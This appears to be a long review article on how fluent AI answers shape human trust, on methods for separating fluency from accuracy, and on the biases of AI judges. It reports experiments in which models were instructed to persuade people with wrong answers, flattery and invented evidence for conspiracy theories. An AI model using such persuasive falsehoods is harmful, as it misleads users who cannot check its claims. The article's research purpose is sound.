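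In a second experiment, the researchers varied the length of the explanations and the confidence they expressed. Readers trusted long explanations, typically of 64 to 115 words, more than short ones of 24 to 34 words, and short ones more than a bare statement such as "I am somewhat sure that the answer is [A]". The extra words did not help readers tell right answers from wrong ones. Readers scored 54% with long explanations and 57% with the bare statements. Expressed confidence also strongly affected trust, which fell with "I am not sure" and rose with "I am sure".

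Most of these readers knew little about the subjects. On the multiple-choice questions, they chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they overruled it, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions.

Extra material can raise people's confidence in a judgment without making it correct. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), people judged claims using a model's explanations, retrieved passages or both. Their average confidence was above 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1 even when they judged wrongly. Confidence was lower with explanations alone than with retrieved passages.

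Models can also remove a human writer's expressions of doubt. *Lost Before Translation* (2026) passed two texts about artificial sweeteners, one hedged and one assertive, through a long chain of AI rewriting. The hedged language became more assertive, and readers trusted the final versions more than the originals, by 0.74 points for one text and 1.18 for the other. Their intentions to act on the texts did not rise in proportion.

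### Conversation and track record

A chatbot's conversational style can also make false information more believable. In *Chat but Verify*, Liao and Sundar told 477 people that they were helping to test a new health assistant. Each person sent it one of several prepared prompts and received false information in either a more conversational or a less conversational style. One reply claimed that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy against cancer. People found the more conversational version more credible. Liao and Sundar attribute this to a weaker sense of dealing with a machine. People tend to think of machines as mechanical and incapable of judgement.

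Politeness had the opposite effect in an experiment with a difficult quiz, which Pak, Rovira and McLaughlin report in *Polite AI mitigates user susceptibility to AI hallucinations*. Politeness and chattiness are different qualities, and neither result shows how every friendly style affects readers.

People who use the same assistant repeatedly might learn how far to trust it. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 123 students. Each answered 30 questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with GPT-4.5, which was instructed to argue for an assigned answer. In the first four conversations, the assigned answers were all correct, half correct or all wrong, depending on the student's group. Students saw the right answer after each conversation.

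On the fifth question, the model always argued against the student's answer. Students switched 95% of the time if it had been right on all four earlier questions, 80% if it had been right on half of them, and 61% if it had been wrong on all of them. They were unsure of this question, so about 40% would have switched by chance, which means the model still persuaded some students after four errors in a row. Students in the last group noticed that it was often wrong, but they thought the errors were about as likely to be honest mistakes as the result of instructions to mislead.

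In later experiments, people who received feedback accepted an always-correct assistant's answer 67% of the time and an always-wrong one's 21%. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, and Jones and colleagues found no reliable difference between the two assistants. Trust started high and fell only when people saw evidence of errors, rather than building gradually as the assistant gave correct answers.

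People accepted advice from a model 83% of the time, compared with 65% for advice from other participants. Conversation with a model persuaded them far more than a hint that only gave the model's answer. Flattery was the tactic most strongly associated with successful persuasion.

These students faced hard questions and a model instructed to persuade them by any means, including false information. An ordinary assistant doesn't set out to mislead. But the lack of feedback is realistic, because people often ask about things they don't know and may never learn whether the answer was right.

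### Does the truth persuade better?

If readers can tell good arguments from bad ones, a model should be more persuasive when it argues for something true. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. A model then argued either for or against the theory, and the participant rated their belief again. A second model fact-checked the theories and classified 91% of them as false.

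| Model and instructions | Change in belief, model argued for the theory | Change in belief, model argued against it | False claims when arguing for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% |
| GPT-4o, standard | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% |
| GPT-4o, told to be accurate | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 | 88.6% |
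| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 | 82.1% |

Neither the arguments for the conspiracy nor those against it had a consistent advantage, except where the model had to be accurate. In the first two studies, people also rated the arguments for the conspiracy as stronger and more informative than those against it. Inventing more evidence did not obviously help, since Claude made about half as many false claims as Gemini but moved people further towards the theory.

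Instructing the model to be accurate cut the pro-conspiracy effect by roughly two-thirds and left the anti-conspiracy effect almost unchanged. Part of the reduction came from the 15% or so of conversations in which the model refused to argue for the theory or ended up arguing against it. When it complied, its effect was still 64% of the standard model's, because a writer can mislead with true statements by selecting them carefully and leaving out context. Even without that instruction, GPT-5.2 usually argued against the theory it was told to promote, and belief fell by 14 points.

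There are some signs that people do respond to truth, though the averages don't show them. In the first study, 16% of people moved by 40 points or more when the model argued against the theory, compared with 7% when it argued for it. People were also more careful about what they would publish. After hearing the case against the theory, the proportion willing to share a post supporting it fell by 24 percentage points. After hearing the case for it, that proportion rose by at most 9 points with any model, and never by a statistically significant amount.

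Jones and colleagues found a similar limit. Arguing for the truth gave their models an advantage only with people who were already very confident in their own answer. Someone with firm knowledge can test an argument against what they know, which a person asking about an unfamiliar subject can't do.

### What makes readers more careful

Correction works well when it is specific. In Costello and colleagues' first study, people misled by the model then learned that it had deceived them and saw its false claims rebutted in a second conversation. Their belief fell by 19 points, to about 6 points below where it had started. Few people who read a false answer at home will get such an immediate and thorough correction.

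Checking a chatbot's answers helps the people who do it. Liao and Sundar compared four designs: no verification option, a small icon warning of possible errors, an optional button for checking the information, and a button that users had to click. Only people who clicked a button trusted the chatbot less. McVerry (2026) reports in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* that nearly half of those given the optional button used it. People who choose to check may be more doubtful to begin with, so the optional button probably accounts for only part of their lower trust.

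General warnings have a mixed record. In an experiment with 419 people, a warning about hallucinations lowered the perceived accuracy of texts with minor or major errors but had no significant effect on genuine ones. This is the ideal result, because people read more closely instead of distrusting everything. But in another experiment, with 508 people, a disclaimer about a chatbot's uncertain training data made no significant difference to trust. Jones and colleagues told their students that the adviser "may not always be correct" and asked them to think critically, but the always-wrong model still persuaded most of them on the last question.

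Wording that matches the model's real confidence helps readers more than a blanket warning does. Steyvers and colleagues estimated its effect by keeping only the ratings where the explanation's wording happened to match the model's probability, such as "I am not sure" for a doubtful answer. In these cases, readers' confidence was closer to the model's actual accuracy, and they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The answers they chose were no more accurate, because knowing that an answer is doubtful does not give readers a better one. To benefit, they would need to look the question up, which the experiment did not allow for.

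*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) describes earlier work in which numerical confidence scores improved people's trust but not their decisions. It also describes a comparison by Kim and colleagues, in which explanations made people rely more on both correct and incorrect answers. Sources and visible inconsistencies within an answer made them rely less on the incorrect ones.

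In Jones and colleagues' experiments, people who enjoy effortful thinking were the hardest to sway. Costello and colleagues found that frequent users of AI shifted their beliefs less than others, and educated people slightly less, while people who trusted AI shifted more, both towards the conspiracy theory and away from it. Resistance doesn't show that a reader can tell good answers from bad ones, because someone who is merely hard to persuade will reject both.

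## Experiments that separate fluency from accuracy

When people rate a model's answers, fluency and accuracy both affect the rating, so the rating alone cannot measure either. To separate them, an experiment has to vary one while holding the other fixed. It also has to check which answers are right by some means that doesn't depend on how they read, such as a database, a calculation or a document that the experimenter has altered. The experimenters should write down in advance which result would favour which view, since people can fit almost any result to their view afterwards.

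If better prediction mainly improves truth-tracking, a newer model should label more true claims and fewer false claims as true than an older model does, even when the claims are written in the same style. If better prediction mainly makes errors harder to notice, readers should find it harder to tell the newer model's right answers from its wrong ones. Both could happen at once, so experiments need to measure the model's accuracy separately from readers' ability to spot its errors.

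Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, wrote down seven predictions before testing the newest models as judges of other models' answers. They expected three models with built-in reasoning to show almost no tendency to favor an answer because of its position, but only one of the three stayed within the limit they had set in advance.

### Crossing fluency with truth

The most direct design presents true and false statements in both fluent and plain versions. A judge (a person or a model) accepts or rejects each one. The table shows an invented result.

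| | True statements accepted | False statements accepted | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluent | 90% | 70% | 20 points |
| Plain | 75% | 30% | 45 points |
| Difference | 15 points | 40 points | |

On average, truth raises the judge's acceptance rate by 32.5 percentage points and fluency raises it by 27.5. But fluency also shrinks the gap between how often the judge accepts true statements and how often it accepts false ones, from 45 points to 20. If half the statements of each style are true, the judge classifies 72.5% of the plain ones correctly and only 60% of the fluent ones.

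Some of that drop could come from general leniency. Fluency triples the odds that the judge accepts a true statement, from 3:1 to 9:1. If it also tripled the odds for false statements, from 3:7 to 9:7, the judge would accept 56% of fluent false statements, and the gap between true and false would be 34 points. In the example, fluency multiplies the odds for false statements by more than five, which leaves a gap of only 20 points. So fluency makes this judge worse at telling true from false, as well as more lenient.

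A small study can easily miss this effect. With 100 independent judgements of each kind, the 25-point drop has a margin of error of about 16 points. With 30 of each, the margin is about 30 points, so the drop might be due to chance, although the study would still detect the average effect of fluency.

These experiments can also mislead if making a statement more fluent changes what it says. *Style Outweighs Substance* (2024) therefore prompted a model to change only the style of an answer and leave any factual errors in place. Someone still has to check that the model complied, and programs that measure text similarity are poorly suited to this. *Focus On Facts* (Adeola, 2026) made two new versions of an abstract about charged particles near a magnesium surface. One was a wordier rewrite with the same facts, and the other changed only "magnesium" to "beryllium". Across 8,327 such cases, a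 small similarity model rated the false copy as closer to the original 99.58% of the time. After training for this task, it still did so in about 71% of cases.

The rewrites in that collection averaged 574 words, compared with 116 for the originals, so an experiment that used them would test length along with style.

### Training for style alone

Researchers can train a model to write in a different style and see whether its accuracy changes. In 2023 many developers were training small open models on ChatGPT's answers, and some reported that their models nearly matched ChatGPT. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues tested this claim in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), using models of up to 13 billion parameters. Crowdworkers rated about 70% of the best imitation model's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's.

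The imitation models had learned ChatGPT's style. According to GPT-4, the share of their answers with an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 98%. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the imitation models also used one 81% of the time, up from 13%. But their scores on Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge, fell.

| | 7 billion parameters | 13 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Before imitation training | 17 | 20 |
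| After training on general ChatGPT conversations | 10 | 15 |
| After training on ChatGPT's answers to factual questions | 22 | 27 |

ChatGPT scored 31. In one example, an imitation model explained a machine-learning method with the same opening, list and summary as ChatGPT, but its explanation was completely wrong.

The experiment shows that ratings can rise without any gain in accuracy, but it is weaker evidence that the models lost knowledge. Gudibande and colleagues attribute the lower scores to a mismatch between conversational training and the tests, and Natural Questions requires an exact match with a short answer. The models were also trained on more than style, since ChatGPT's answers contain facts. The later study of warm and cold replies had a better control, because it trained models on the same conversations in two styles.

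Some of the accuracy that models lose during fine-tuning may be due to the training method. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026), ordinary instruction tuning lowered a small model's accuracy on held-out facts by 7.4 points from its peak. Limiting how far the model's outputs could drift reduced the drop to 1.7 points, and training only some of its parameters reduced it to 0.9. Neither change made the model worse at following instructions.

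Imitation can also teach more than style. *Supervised Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reviews later work in which small models learned to solve complex problems from a stronger model's long written reasoning, often with few examples. A model can learn from a written method how to solve other problems, but it can't infer one person's birthday from another's.

Researchers can also remove a style from a model. In *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs*, Anand, Singh and colleagues (2026) gave base and post-trained versions of the same models the same human-written openings and kept only continuations of similar length. Pangram, a program that detects AI writing, flagged 98.5% of the post-trained models' texts and 9.2% of the base models'. They then calculated the average difference in internal activity between the two versions and removed activity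 along that direction while the post-trained model wrote. For eight of 11 models, the share of texts that Pangram flagged fell by 73 to 98 percentage points.

However, an AI judge also rated the altered models' texts as somewhat less fluent and less relevant than the originals. The direction therefore affected more than style, so if the altered models were also less accurate, the loss of style might not be the reason.

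### When fluency fails first

Most of these experiments look for fluent text that is wrong. Finding accurate text that is not fluent shows that the two abilities can fail independently. Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues reported such a case in September 2026, in *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input*. They asked nine open models to express short data records, each with a subject, a relation and an object, in natural sentences. The models wrote in English, Czech, Slovak and Upper Sorbian, a Slavic language with about 25,000 speakers in Germany.

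An AI judge, Kimi K3, scored each text from 1 to 5 for faithfulness and again for fluency. For faithfulness, it compared the text with the records and penalised omissions and unsupported claims. For fluency, it judged only how natural the text sounded, and it saw only the names from the records.

In English, the two models with more than 100 billion parameters averaged 4.97 for faithfulness and about 4.43 for fluency. In Upper Sorbian, their faithfulness was still 4.85, but their fluency fell to 3.53, probably because the prompt supplied the facts while the models had to produce the grammar of a language that was rare in their training data. The opposite problem arises when a model is asked for an obscure person's birthday, because it can write a grammatical answer without having the fact.

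Small models' faithfulness in Upper Sorbian fell to 1.43, but that figure is hard to interpret because the score also penalised texts in the wrong language and records copied unchanged. Small models often made both mistakes, so part of the drop reflects a failure to write Upper Sorbian at all.

The fluency score is the less certain of the two. Kimi's fluency ratings agreed only moderately with the researchers' own and were half a point stricter on average, with differences between languages. None of the researchers who rated the texts spoke Upper Sorbian, though all knew the related Czech and Slovak well. *M-GATE* (2026) gives reason to doubt AI judges of grammar more generally. It found that models that translated competently were close to chance at deciding whether a sentence was grammatical, and usually erred by accepting ungrammatical ones. Fluent speakers would be a better check. Their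 ratings could be kept separate from accuracy with instructions like those in *Fluent Alignment with Disfluent Judges* (2025), which tell raters to compare the language of two responses and ignore whether the content is accurate or relevant.

Faithfulness here means agreement with the supplied records, many of which were deliberately false. A sentence could score 5 and still be untrue.

### Scoring only the fluent answers

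If a test mixes clumsy and fluent answers, a program that seems to detect falsehood may partly be detecting bad writing. Scoring the fluent answers separately avoids this. Sinha, Gamba and colleagues (2025) built a dataset that makes this possible, described in *Confabulations from ACL Publications (CAP)*. Native speakers of nine languages wrote 900 questions about prize-winning papers on language technology, then labelled more than 7,000 answers from 16 models separately for factual errors and for fluency. The researchers count an answer as a hallucination only if it is both fluent and false.

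The models' main problem was factual accuracy in English, Spanish, French, Hindi and Bengali, but fluency in Gujarati and Telugu.

Sinha and colleagues tested six hallucination detectors and scored them with macro-F1, which accounts for missed cases and false alarms in each class and averages the results. A perfect detector scores 1, and random guessing scores about 0.5 when the classes are equally common. Scores ranged from 0.294 to 0.459 on all answers and from 0.407 to 0.530 on fluent ones. Clumsy text therefore explains part of the detectors' failure, but even the best did little better than guessing on fluent answers. Scores also didn't improve in every language, and the best detector's score in Spanish fell from 0.494 on all answers to 0.457 on fluent ones.

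Scoring only fluent answers can produce a false ranking of models. Suppose models X and Y each answer 1,000 questions. X gives 900 fluent answers, of which 540 are right, and Y gives 400, of which 300 are right. Y scores higher, 75% to 60%, even though X gave more answers that were both fluent and right. Y may write fluently only about familiar subjects, where it is also more likely to be right. A fair report therefore gives both the share of answers that are fluent and the accuracy of those answers.

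### Changing what shouldn't matter, and what should

An invariance test varies only the speaker, the wording or the user's stated view and counts how often the model's answer changes. Some answers change even when the prompt is identical, because a model's words are often sampled at random.

Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, correct for this by sending each original prompt twice:

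excess = share of answers that change with the cue − share that change on repetition

If 10% of answers change when a title is added and 4% change when the same prompt is repeated, the excess is 6 points. Subtracting the repetition rate can reverse a comparison. Lukassen and colleagues compared language models with typed decision models, which return a probability for each allowed answer and write no text. Before the subtraction, the typical decision model looked more stable than the typical 2026 language model in eight of 11 tests. Afterward, it looked more stable in only three, because much of the language models' instability was due to chance.

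Adding a sentence can also affect an answer, whatever the sentence says. When Lukassen and colleagues told decision models that one answer's author belonged to a group such as refugees or women, the excess was typically 3 points. With a neutral note, "software engineer", it was 4. Without that control, the experiment would have seemed to show a small prejudice.

Experiments that change a question's wording need similar care, because a clumsy question can be harder to understand, as some of Zhou and colleagues' prompts may have been. *Measuring the Effect of Disfluency in Multilingual Knowledge Probing Benchmarks* (2025) found that models recalled more facts when questions were translated as whole sentences than when names were inserted into fixed templates, which often made the questions ungrammatical. A test that uses template questions may therefore underestimate what a model knows.

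Some opinions, such as an expert's, are evidence, so the experimenter has to decide before the test which cues should affect the answer and by how much.

A model that always answered "yes" would pass every invariance test, so a second test has to check that answers change when the facts change. The usual method is to change a fact in a supplied document. Kochelka and colleagues did this by swapping names, dates and places in their records for others of the same type. After the swap, one record dated the Battle of White Mountain to 2013, but Llama 4 Scout gave the true date, 1620, even though its instructions were to use only the record.

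Such failures were rare. With Kimi as the AI judge, average faithfulness on matched records was only 0.049 points lower for altered facts than for real ones. The difference was 0.177 when DeepSeek V4 Pro judged the same texts, which would have supported a much stronger conclusion. The researchers trust Kimi's scores more because they agreed better with human ratings.

In such a test, "1620" is the correct date historically, but it is the wrong answer if the task is to report what the record says. A model that follows every document will pass a fact-change test but also repeat false documents, as many models did with "verified" sources. To measure truth-tracking, an experimenter should therefore also ask for the true date and see whether the false record changes the answer.

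### Correcting preference rankings

Public rankings of models often rely on which of two answers people or AI judges prefer, so they reward length and formatting as well as content. A statistical correction can estimate these effects and remove them. It adds terms to the formula that reward models use:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(strength of A − strength of B + b × difference in length + c × difference in formatting)

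Fitting this formula to many comparisons estimates each model's strength and the effects of length (b) and formatting (c). Suppose A wins 60% of its comparisons with B, which corresponds to a difference of 0.41 inside the brackets. If A's greater length accounts for 0.30 of that, the remaining 0.11 means that A would win only about 53% at equal length. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) cites length-controlled win rates, which Dubois and colleagues introduced in 2024, as a correction of this kind.

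The correction can remove too much, because a longer answer may be better when it contains more information. When Soumik cut answers short, all five AI judges in the study correctly preferred the complete version at least 88% of the time. It can also remove too little, because it covers only the features that somebody measured, so a confident tone would still affect the scores. Even a perfect correction would produce a ranking by preference, and a persuasive false answer could still win.

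### Biases of AI judges

AI judges are much cheaper than people, but they have their own biases. Soumik showed five judges the same content as plain prose and with formatting such as headings and bullet points. An unbiased judge would call every pair a tie. The bias score is the share of verdicts for the formatted version minus the share for the plain one. It was 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.72 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 0.68 for Claude Sonnet 4, 0.40 for Llama 3.3 70B and 0.10 for GPT-4o. In a small comparison on 30 pairs, two people chose the formatted version 57% of the time on average, while every judge except GPT-4o chose it at least 73% of the time.

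Whether language-model judges appear to favour longer answers depends on how researchers test them. Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between verdicts and the difference in length between ordinary answers for any of 21 judges. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the correlation was 0.0025. But when Soumik padded answers without adding content, the same model favoured the longer version, with a bias score of 0.40. Ordinary answers differ in quality as well as length, which may hide a bias towards padding. Not all judges have this bias, and newer ones may penalise padding. All five of the 2026 language models that Lukassen and colleagues tested tended to favour the better answer less when it was padded.

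A judge can repeat its verdicts almost perfectly and still be biased. Norman and colleagues found that Qwen 3 8B was among the most repeatable judges but had the strongest position bias. It chose the answer in one position about 69% of the time, when an unbiased judge would have chosen each position equally often. Showing the judge each pair of answers in both orders exposes this bias, and averaging the two results largely removes it.

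Tone and citations still affect recent judges. Lukassen and colleagues found that an emotional rewrite of the better answer lowered a typical decision model's accuracy from 99% to 42%, and tone also biased 2026 language models. The rewrites may have reduced clarity too, so tone may not explain the whole effect. The effect of invented citations depended on which answer contained them. A typical decision model's accuracy rose from 66% to 81% when the citation was in the worse answer, and fell to 41% when it was in the better one. These judges penalized answers with citations, which may have been reasonable, since some of the citations were implausible. An experiment that added citations only to worse answers would have seemed to show that citations make judges more accurate.

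A lack of fluency can also count against a correct answer. In *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (2026), researchers interrupted a model's written reasoning with four true statements, and almost all the LLM judges became less likely to accept its answer.

Agreement with people is not enough to validate a judge of accuracy. Norman and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

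κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

When half the claims are true, chance agreement with the answer key is 50%, and kappa equals t − f, the measure of tracking. On MT-Bench, where the labels record human preferences, Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with people 85% of the time but had a kappa of 0.51. Correcting for chance is unlikely to explain the whole gap, because the researchers put chance agreement at about a third, and at that level 85% agreement would give a kappa of 0.77. The percentage also leaves out comparisons that people called ties, while kappa apparently includes them.

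The choice of labels matters more. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth of 21 judges on MT-Bench, whose labels record which answer people preferred, but 20th on JudgeBench, whose labels record which answer is objectively correct.

### A combined protocol

The following protocol combines these designs:

1. Experts write matched true and false claims, each in a fluent and a plain version of similar length, and confirm that the rewriting has not changed any facts. The experimenters record their predictions.
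2. The model judges every claim. The experimenters calculate t − f separately for fluent and plain claims.
3. The model receives each claim again unchanged, then with a neutral sentence, then with a cue that should not matter, such as the user's opinion. The experimenters count how many verdicts change each time.
4. The experimenters change facts in supplied documents, tell the model to answer from the document, and count how often it gives the new answer. They then ask what is true, to see whether a false document changes the model's answer.
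5. Readers without the answer key judge the model's own free answers. Any AI judge that replaces them sees each pair in both orders, and experts check a sample of its verdicts.

An invented set of results might look like this:

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking on fluent claims | 88% − 14% | 74 points |
| Tracking on plain claims | 86% − 10% | 76 points |
| Effect of any added sentence | 5% − 4% | 1 point |
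| Further effect of the user's opinion | 13% − 5% | 8 points |
| New answer given after the document changed | 186 of 200 | 93% |
| Readers' acceptance of right and wrong answers | 81% − 62% | 19 points |

This model tracks truth about equally well in both styles, but the user's opinion changes some of its verdicts, and its readers accept most of its wrong answers. The 8 points do not show whether those changes made the model less accurate. To find out, the experimenters would recalculate t − f with a correct user opinion present, and again with an incorrect one. Giving the same claims to an older model would show whether tracking had improved, and giving both models' answers to the same readers would show whether errors had become harder to notice.

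## Whether accuracy catches up with fluency as models improve

Large models already write such fluent English that any change in the gap between fluency and accuracy now depends mostly on accuracy. Three predictions are plausible. Accuracy may keep rising until models get facts right about as reliably as grammar, because predicting text better requires a better model of the world. Errors may instead become rarer but harder to notice, because training removes the obvious ones first. Or progress may depend on automatic checking, so that models become very accurate where a program can test their answers but stay unreliable where a person has to judge them.

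A model's errors can become rarer and harder to notice at the same time. Suppose an old model gets 20% of questions wrong and its readers miss half of the errors, while a new model gets 8% wrong and its readers miss 80% of the errors. Readers would then accept wrong answers on 6.4% of questions, down from 10%. Even if they missed every error, the rate would be only 8%, so they would still be better off unless they also began to trust the model with more serious matters. Most studies measure only how often models are wrong, so at best they test indirectly whether errors become harder to notice.

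### From evasion to plausible errors

The best-known evidence that errors become harder to notice comes from models that are now outdated. In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (*Nature*, 2024), Lexin Zhou and colleagues compared older and newer models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families on tasks including addition, anagrams, geography and science questions. Larger models with more post-training gave more right answers. But the early models often avoided questions, while the later ones much more often gave plausible wrong answers, and people who checked the answers frequently missed errors on hard questions.

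The later models still made mistakes on questions that people find easy, so users could not safely stop checking answers even on easy questions.

Part of this pattern depended on how developers trained models at the time, and some developers have since made abstention more common.

### Common sense and truthfulness at different sizes

When TruthfulQA appeared in 2021, larger models were generally less truthful on it than smaller ones. In *Lying Is Just a Phase*, Amin (2026) compared TruthfulQA scores with scores on other tests for 63 base models from 16 families. The main comparison was with HellaSwag, a common-sense test in which the model picks the most plausible ending for a description of an everyday event.

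Among small models, the two scores moved in opposite directions. The correlation was −0.989 across the eight Pythia models, which range from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. Among Llama, Falcon and OPT models with more than seven billion parameters, the scores rose together, with a correlation above 0.78. Across 34 leading models from ten developers, the correlation was 0.72.

One possible explanation is that a small model learns what people commonly write, including their misconceptions, before it has the capacity to learn which writers are right. Amin did not test this, but found that size was not the only factor. The change of direction came at about 0.12 billion parameters for OPT, 1.7 billion for BLOOM and 7 billion for Falcon. Two families, Phi and Qwen3, showed no decline at any size tested, which Amin attributes to more carefully chosen training data. Their developers also changed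 other things, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the data.

For Pythia, the estimated turning point is 3.5 billion parameters, but the margin of error runs from 2.9 to 13.4 billion. The upper end is larger than the largest model in the family, so Pythia's scores are consistent with no reversal. The evidence for a reversal comes mainly from the other families.

A strong correlation between benchmarks is also weaker evidence than it looks. If two scores both change steadily across a few models of increasing size, their correlation will be close to 1 or −1, whatever the cause. It will be just as strong if TruthfulQA falls from 42% to 38% as if it falls from 80% to 20%. The change in points is more informative. From the one-billion-parameter version of OLMo to the seven-billion-parameter version, the score on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, rose by 13.9 points, while the score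 on TruthfulQA stayed at 31.1%.

Amin also divided both scores by each model's width (the number of values in its internal activity at each token). In all five families tested this way, the negative correlation became strongly positive. Amin concludes that narrowness causes the conflict between the two abilities. But dividing both scores by width can produce this result by itself, as an example with three invented models shows.

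| Relative width | Common sense | Truthfulness | Common sense ÷ width | Truthfulness ÷ width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 42 | 30 | 42 |
| 2 | 45 | 38 | 22.5 | 19 |
| 4 | 60 | 35 | 15 | 8.75 |

The original scores move in opposite directions, with a correlation of −0.997. Dividing both by width changes the correlation to +0.98, although the models' truthfulness is unchanged. Both scores now fall because width grows much faster than either of them. Amin acknowledges that dividing by a shared, growing number can create a spurious positive correlation, and relies on a separate measurement of the models' output stage to support the explanation.

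The results therefore fit the prediction that accuracy rises as models improve, at least above a certain size and on well-known misconceptions. They don't show how far it will rise. Post-training and exposure to TruthfulQA's published answers may also have raised the leading models' scores.

### How errors spread within an answer

Benchmark questions usually require one fact, but people often ask for answers that contain many. In *Reliability Scales Inversely*, Chakrabarti (2026) studied how accuracy changes from the start to the end of a long answer. Eleven open models from three families each answered three sets of prompts. Chakrabarti had each factual claim checked, then fitted a curve relating the chance of an error to the claim's position in the answer.

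The table shows results for the Qwen3 family on one set of prompts, LongFact++. The error rates at the end can be calculated from the two columns before them.

| Parameters | Error rate at the start | Relative rise by the end | Error rate at the end | Supported claims overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 63% | 14% | 72% | 37% |
| 1.7 billion | 38% | 49% | 57% | 52% |
| 4 billion | 27% | 87% | 49% | 59% |
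| 8 billion | 21% | 97% | 42% | 65% |
| 14 billion | 19% | 82% | 34% | 69% |
| 32 billion | 11% | 153% | 28% | 75% |

The largest model makes fewer errors than the smallest at the start of an answer, at the end and overall. The paper bases its statement that "bigger language models are less reliable" on the relative increase in error rate over the course of an answer, which is 153% for the largest model and 14% for the smallest. In absolute terms, the largest model's rate rises by 17 percentage points from a low base, and the smallest model's by 9 points from a high one.

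Part of the contrast is arithmetic. An error rate that starts at 63% can rise by at most 59% in relative terms before it reaches 100%. The paper's most striking figure, a 39-fold growth in the relative rise from the smaller model to the larger one, comes from a different set of prompts. On those prompts, the 1.7-billion-parameter model started with an error rate of 90%, which could rise by at most 11%, and it rose by 5.8%. The 32-billion-parameter model's rate started at 14% and rose by 230%.

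Odds have no such ceiling, so they allow a fairer comparison. On those prompts, the odds of an error grew about 2.2-fold over the course of an answer for the smaller model and 5.2-fold for the larger. Larger models' accuracy declines faster within an answer, but the difference is much smaller than 39-fold.

The benefit of size can also nearly disappear by the end of a long answer. On questions about subjects taken from real conversations with chatbots, the fitted error rate at the start of an answer was 89% for the smallest Qwen3 model and 45% for the largest. By the end, the rates were about 92% and 85%. The pattern was irregular, since the 14-billion-parameter model ended at about 70%, lower than the largest model.

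### Bias, risk and felt uncertainty

Chakrabarti explains the decline by comparing each model with a stronger one, called the oracle. At every point in the text, both give a probability to each token x that might come next. Their disagreement about that token is

δ(x) = log p(x) according to the model − log p(x) according to the oracle

It is positive when the model thinks x likelier than the oracle does. Bias is the average of δ over the tokens that the model might write, weighted by the model's own probabilities. Risk is the variance of δ, or how widely the disagreement differs from token to token. The average squared disagreement is then

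bias² + risk

Felt uncertainty is the entropy of the model's token probabilities, which is high when probability is spread over many tokens. The name does not imply that the model feels anything. Felt uncertainty is the only one of the three that can be calculated without the oracle. Two invented examples, each a choice between two tokens, show how it can fail to reveal risk.

| | Model's probabilities | Oracle's probabilities | Felt uncertainty | Bias | Risk |
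|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both undecided | 50%, 50% | 50%, 50% | 0.69 | 0 | 0 |
| Model nearly certain | 95%, 5% | 99.9%, 0.1% | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.75 |

In the second row, the model confidently favors the same token as the oracle. But 5% of the time it will write a token to which the oracle gives almost no probability. Chakrabarti calls this combination of low uncertainty and high risk "precarious".

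When a model makes a false claim, felt uncertainty, bias and risk all jump. The false words then become part of the text that the model continues. Felt uncertainty falls by half within one token, because the model can easily continue a sentence fluently whether or not it is true. Bias and risk take three to five tokens to fall by half. For example, if a biography has just given the wrong university, the model can name a professor there with little felt uncertainty, although the oracle would assign the whole sentence a low probability.

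False claims therefore tend to follow one another. Relative risk is the chance of a false claim after another false claim divided by the chance after a true one. It rose from 1.08 for the Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters to 1.71 for the one with eight billion. Between the same two models, the chance of a false claim after a true one fell from 74% to 29%. Together, these figures imply that the chance after a false claim fell from about 80% to about 50%.

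So the larger model was less likely to make an error after either a true claim or a false one, but the ratio grew because its accuracy improved more after true claims. Its runs of false claims were also shorter. In Chakrabarti's counts, the first false claim in a run was followed directly by an average of about six more in the smallest model's answers and 2.2 more in the eight-billion-parameter model's.

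A hard subject could produce runs of false claims without any error causing the next. The pattern remained when Chakrabarti compared only answers that contained both true and false claims, but some parts of an answer may still be harder than others. In a stronger test, a program changed the model's probabilities as it wrote, reducing risk but leaving bias unchanged wherever the model and the oracle diverged sharply. The share of false claims in the rest of the answer fell by 35% to 74% across six models. Reducing risk only between a false claim and the next claim prevented 21% to 60% of the second errors.

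These effects are large, but the method needs the oracle's probabilities at every step to steer the model away from tokens to which the oracle assigns low probability. Some of the gain may therefore come from the stronger model's knowledge. The experiment supports the view that errors in the text lead to more errors, but it doesn't rule out missing knowledge as the underlying cause.

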